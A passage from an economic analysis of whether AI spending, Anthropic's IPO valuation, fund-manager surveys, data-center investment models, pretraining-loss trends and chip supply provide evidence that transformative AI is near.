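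In the past year Anthropic grew far faster than any of these rates, but growing 42 percent a year is much harder from $81 billion than from $9 billion. It also had an operating loss in its latest quarter, so a profit of 30 percent of revenue is a demanding assumption. Still, $470 billion is less than half a percent of current world output. Anthropic could justify its first-day price by becoming an exceptionally profitable software business in an economy that otherwise grows as usual.

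The price is also consistent with investors hoping for more. If they saw a 5 percent chance that Anthropic would be worth $20 trillion in five years, they could pay the same $1.75 trillion while expecting growth of only 34 percent a year in the other 95 percent of cases, so we can't tell from the share price how much of it is a bet on transformative AI.

A first-day price is also a noisy measure of what investors as a whole believe. The shares on offer were only about 5 percent of the fully diluted total, so a small group of enthusiastic buyers may have set the price. According to Forlini, the shares were trading 45 percent above the offer price by December 4, a price that values the company at about $2.2 trillion. At that valuation, and with the assumptions in the first row, Anthropic would need about $580 billion of revenue in five years, or growth of 48 percent a year. Investors had raised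 their valuation by about a quarter in two weeks, without a new quarterly report.

### The fall sell-off and the fund managers' doubts

Anthropic's shares rose while many others were falling. US share indexes were at seven-month lows on its first day of trading (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Shares fell again on December 4, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Nvidia fell 8 percent, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12 percent. OpenAI's sales weren't the only cause, since Nvidia's chief executive had testified before a Senate committee the day before. OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors, even after lowering both its target valuation and the amount it wanted, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Forlini.

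A small drop in expected growth can cause a large fall in share prices. In the Anthropic example, if investors came to expect growth of 35 percent a year instead of 42, the company would be worth 23 percent less, even if their views on transformative AI stayed the same. The sell-off is therefore not reliable evidence of how soon investors expect such AI to arrive.

In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, a record 38 percent said companies were overinvesting, according to Eastmoney's *美银基金经理调查* (2026). *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that 52 percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

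The share of managers who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk rose from 23 percent in October to 34 percent in November, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). Asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38 percent chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30 percent chose private credit.

The managers had only partly acted on these doubts. In October, the share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 37 percentage points. In November, after the largest monthly cut since June 2006, the difference was still 12 points. The managers also held very little cash, and only 3 percent predicted a recession.

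A fund manager who thinks companies are overinvesting may still expect AI to transform the economy. British railway investors in the 1840s correctly expected railways to be important but still lost money. The survey questions cover spending, bonds and the next few months. A manager whose clients judge results every year also has little reason to hold a position that pays off only if AI transforms the economy in the 2040s.

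## Which spending levels would signal transformative AI

A level of spending is evidence that transformative AI is near only if companies are more likely to reach that level when it is near than when it isn't. Even $1 trillion a year would not be evidence if companies would spend as much to build a good software business.

Here is an invented example. An observer gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years. The observer also thinks AI spending has an 80 percent chance of soon passing a certain level if transformative AI is coming, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Out of 100 possible futures:

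- transformative AI is coming in 20, and spending passes the level in 16 of those,
- it isn't coming in 80, and spending passes the level in 32 of those.

If spending passes the level, transformative AI is coming in 16 of the 48 futures that remain possible, or 33 percent. If spending stays below it, the chance falls to 4 in 52, or about 8 percent.

The observer's estimate would rise from 20 percent to 80 percent if spending reached a level that companies had only a 5 percent chance of reaching without transformative AI. It would stay at 20 percent if they were equally likely to reach that level either way. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly. Earlier booms give a little evidence about how likely high spending is without transformative AI, since British railway companies spent 7 percent of GDP in 1847 without any jump in growth.

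### Dollar figures from the Wachters' model

Wachter and Wachter's model predicts dollar amounts that can be compared with actual spending. It assumes an even chance of another 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity in 2029, and again in 2030. In the simplest version, companies adjust their data centers to the right size within a year, and they spend about $1.7 trillion in 2028 in every scenario. They have to choose that amount before they know whether the first of these jumps will come, so we can't use 2028 spending to tell which scenario we are in.

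Spending in the scenarios diverges in 2029, when companies own about $3.0 trillion of AI capital. If no jump has come by then, they spend $0.7 trillion, only to replace the quarter of their capital that wears out. If a jump has come, they want 2.7 times as much capital and spend $5.8 trillion to get it within a year.

No industry could build that fast, so the Wachters also calculate smoother paths in which, each year from 2029 on, companies close a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. The table applies that rule to their figures, in trillions of dollars.

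| Further jumps | 2028 | 2029, instant | 2029, gradual | 2030, gradual | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2029 only | 1.7 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2030 only | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Both years | 1.7 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

With gradual building, a jump in 2029 raises that year's spending about threefold instead of eightfold. That rise would clearly distinguish a jump from the model's other scenarios, but not from continued growth at the recent rate. If hyperscalers keep increasing their spending at that rate, they will spend $3.1 trillion in 2029, more than the model's $2.4 trillion after a jump.

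A fall in spending is also hard to interpret. If a jump comes in 2029 but not in 2030, spending drops by half in 2030 even though AI is as productive as before. Companies no longer see a 50% chance of another jump, so they stop building for one.

The Wachters chose the one-third rule for convenience. Standard models of adjustment costs predict that investment surges right after a shock and then slows, but actual AI spending has accelerated. Their slides also include two simpler paths. In one, spending stays flat at $1.1 trillion a year. In the other, which they labeled "transformative", it grows 50 percent a year to $1.6 trillion in 2028 and $2.5 trillion in 2029. On those simpler paths, spending of $1.6 trillion in 2028 would be a promising sign of transformative AI, but in the full model companies spend slightly more than that in every scenario.

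Even spending of $5.8 trillion in 2029 wouldn't establish that AI was transformative. In the model, spending that year is the same whether one or two further jumps are coming, and one jump would add only about 20 percent to GDP by 2030. Still, modest improvements in office work couldn't support that much spending. Companies would then own about $8 trillion of AI capital, which would have to earn $3.2 trillion a year at the Wachters' rate of 40 percent. That is a fifth of what American employers pay in wages and benefits, and about 6 percent of what workers earn worldwide.

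Whether a buildout appears to cross a threshold also depends on whether it is measured in gigawatts or dollars. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the Wachters' long-run capital would amount to 141 gigawatts with no further jump, 380 with one and 1,020 with two. Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts 200 gigawatts, which is closest to the Wachters' case with no further jump. But at his cost of about $40 billion per gigawatt, those data centers would cost $8 trillion, which falls between the Wachters' one-jump and two-jump cases.

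### False alarms

A race can raise spending even if companies' expectations for AI don't change. In the Bank for International Settlements' model, competition pushes investment to between 1.5 and 3 times the efficient level. Suppose the observer in the example realizes that a race raises the chance of passing that spending level without transformative AI from 40 to 60 percent. Passing it would then raise the observer's estimated chance of transformative AI from 20 percent to only 25.

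Cheap credit has a similar effect. In the Wachters' formula, if the required return falls from 15 to 10 percent, companies want 22 percent more capital at the same level of productivity. That would add about $370 billion of building to the $1.67 trillion of capital they would have at the end of 2027. Cheap credit is probably not the main cause of today's boom, because long-term real interest rates are at their highest in two decades. But it could cause a later surge, so anyone interpreting one should check whether borrowing costs fell first.

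Large ordinary profits are harder to rule out as the cause of high spending. A developer whose coding tools sell well has more cash and a better reason to build, and investors can see the sales. Spending would rise quickly even if everyone involved expected only a very good software business. Higher chip prices would also raise spending without adding computing power.

Managers could also be right that AI is valuable but wrong about how to build it. The Wachters warn in their slides that the industry may be on the wrong technological path and that scaling laws, the regular improvements from training larger models on more data, may break down. Companies would then have spent trillions of dollars on equipment for a method that had stopped working.

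If computing power is what limits AI, spending brings transformative AI closer even when it is driven by a race or cheap credit rather than a belief that transformative AI is near. The observer's two probabilities should therefore account for both the spending's possible effect on timing and what it reveals about the spenders' beliefs.

### Better algorithms can get ahead of spending

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that suggest its models had begun improving much faster. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called *pretraining*. *Pretraining loss* measures how poorly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed pretraining loss as a common measure of progress in the paper *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company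 stands.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyzes the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. If the measure uses natural logarithms, the probability that models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times as fast, depending on how METR fits the trend.

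The industry's total spending had no such break. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who followed only chip sales or capital expenditure would not have noticed the change in February.

But better algorithms may not be the main cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the earlier spending signalled the improvement in advance, and the loss figures show only when the improvement arrived. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

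The break could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact.

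Loss itself misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index. Much of that gain came from *reinforcement learning*, a stage after pretraining in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage.

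The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in two broad capability indexes to match the one in loss. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, so test scores and loss can improve at different times. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December. They also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

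METR's study of Anthropic, summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is better evidence that capability can advance without matching spending. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data on models, training computation and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

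Better data and methods can greatly reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, developers needed about 44 times less computation for the same result after six years. A company could therefore improve its models a great deal without raising its training budget.

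Some algorithmic progress depends on spending, however. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one method cuts the computation needed by a tenth at 10²⁰ FLOP and by three quarters at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that stopped buying chips might never see the larger gain. Davidson thinks this is probably only a small obstacle to AI speeding up its own development, given how companies are likely to measure progress.

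### Shortages hide demand

Chip supply limits how much companies can spend on chips. If manufacturers can deliver only $100 billion of chips at current prices, companies will spend $100 billion whether they want $150 billion or $500 billion of chips. If manufacturers don't raise their prices, the extra demand appears mainly in higher rental prices for existing chips.

The AI industry is still in roughly this position, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Chip rents rose in early 2026. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that we would expect prices to rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. We would also expect this if ordinary customers wanted more coding help, so rents show a shortage but not how people plan to use the chips.

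The supply of AI computing power may grow more slowly than it has recently. The world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but new sales are growing only 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, growth in the total will slow toward the same rate.

Spending can jump when a bottleneck clears, even if no one's expectations for AI have changed. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. According to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful. Customers had probably planned those purchases well before the third quarter.

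Spending also understates what the chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If AI agents ever do a large share of the economy's work, their number could grow several times faster than the budget for running them.

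### Models that developers don't sell

A developer may gain more from a strong model by using it than by selling it. Suppose a company could sell access to a new model for $10 billion a year, or use the same chips to have it do research worth $15 billion to the company. It would keep the model for its own research and report $10 billion less in annual revenue than if it had sold access. Developers would face this choice more often as AI became more useful for AI research.

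Developers already have models they haven't released. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2. Every model exists for a while before its release, so this alone doesn't mean OpenAI is withholding the model for profit. Sales figures can't show what an unreleased model is worth, but the company's computing bill includes the cost of running it, mixed in with other costs.

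### Measures that might separate the cases better

A company that signs contracts running into the 2030s must expect to need the capacity for a long time. These contracts are fairly easy to observe. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft has signed leases that begin as late as its 2031 financial year. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments is due after 2030.

But companies that expect a lasting software business have at least as much reason to sign long contracts as companies that expect transformative AI. A company that expected a sudden breakthrough in 2028 might care more about getting chips this year than about a building in 2031. Contract length also depends on lenders, who want a reliable tenant before they finance a data center. Announced plans are even weaker evidence. SpaceX's goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year would cost $1.25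 trillion a year at the Wachters' figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, but the goal doesn't oblige SpaceX to buy anything.

**The share of computing used for research** would be a better signal than total spending. Research doesn't bring in revenue until later, so a developer that shifts computing from customers to research is betting on future models. But the public figures are scattered, and Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI covers 2024, before most of the current boom.

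Research's share of spending can also change when the developer's plans haven't. If a developer spends $50 on research and $50 on serving customers, research is half the total. If better software then halves the cost of serving the same customers, research rises to two-thirds. Ruling this out would require knowing the research budget in dollars as well as the share.

**Declining to sell capacity.** If a developer could sell $100 of model use but runs an experiment on the same chips instead, it must expect the experiment to be worth at least $100. Doing this often would be strong evidence that it valued research above a profitable business. Customers can see usage limits and waiting lists, but not how the developer uses its chips, and in a shortage it may turn one customer away to serve another. Anthropic's expensive short-notice purchases of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that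 it would pay extra to avoid choosing between research and sales, but its accounts don't show how much of that capacity went to customers.

If AI were taking over more valuable work, revenue per unit of computing should rise. Friar's figures allow a rough check of this for OpenAI, and Anthropic's accounts show its revenue per dollar spent on computing.

| Developer and period | Revenue compared with computing |
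|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | $10 billion per gigawatt |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $10 billion per gigawatt |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $10.5 billion per gigawatt |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $1.38 per dollar of computing |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $2.07 per dollar of computing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.72 per dollar of computing |

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt looks like the start of an economic transformation. OpenAI's barely changed while its capacity grew more than ninefold, which was a good result for a business cutting its prices. Anthropic's rose as the company filled capacity it had already contracted for, then fell when it had to buy more at a higher price.

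Revenue per gigawatt has a serious flaw as a measure, because the gigawatts include computing used for research. Suppose OpenAI used half of its 1.9 gigawatts to serve customers, then moved a quarter of that half to research. If revenue fell in proportion, it would drop from $20 billion to $15 billion, or from $10.5 billion to $7.9 billion per gigawatt. The company would look weaker by this measure even though it was investing more in future models.

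Reading several measures together helps only if they provide separate information. After the first signal, the observer in the example put the probability at 33 percent. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise it to 50 percent. But capital expenditure and purchase commitments often come from the same decision to build, so counting them as two independent signals would overstate the evidence.

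Lorica suggests tracking how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI. That is a more direct signal of transformative AI than any spending figure, because AI that speeds up its own development is the main reason to expect this boom to end differently from earlier ones. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR's researchers considered most informative.
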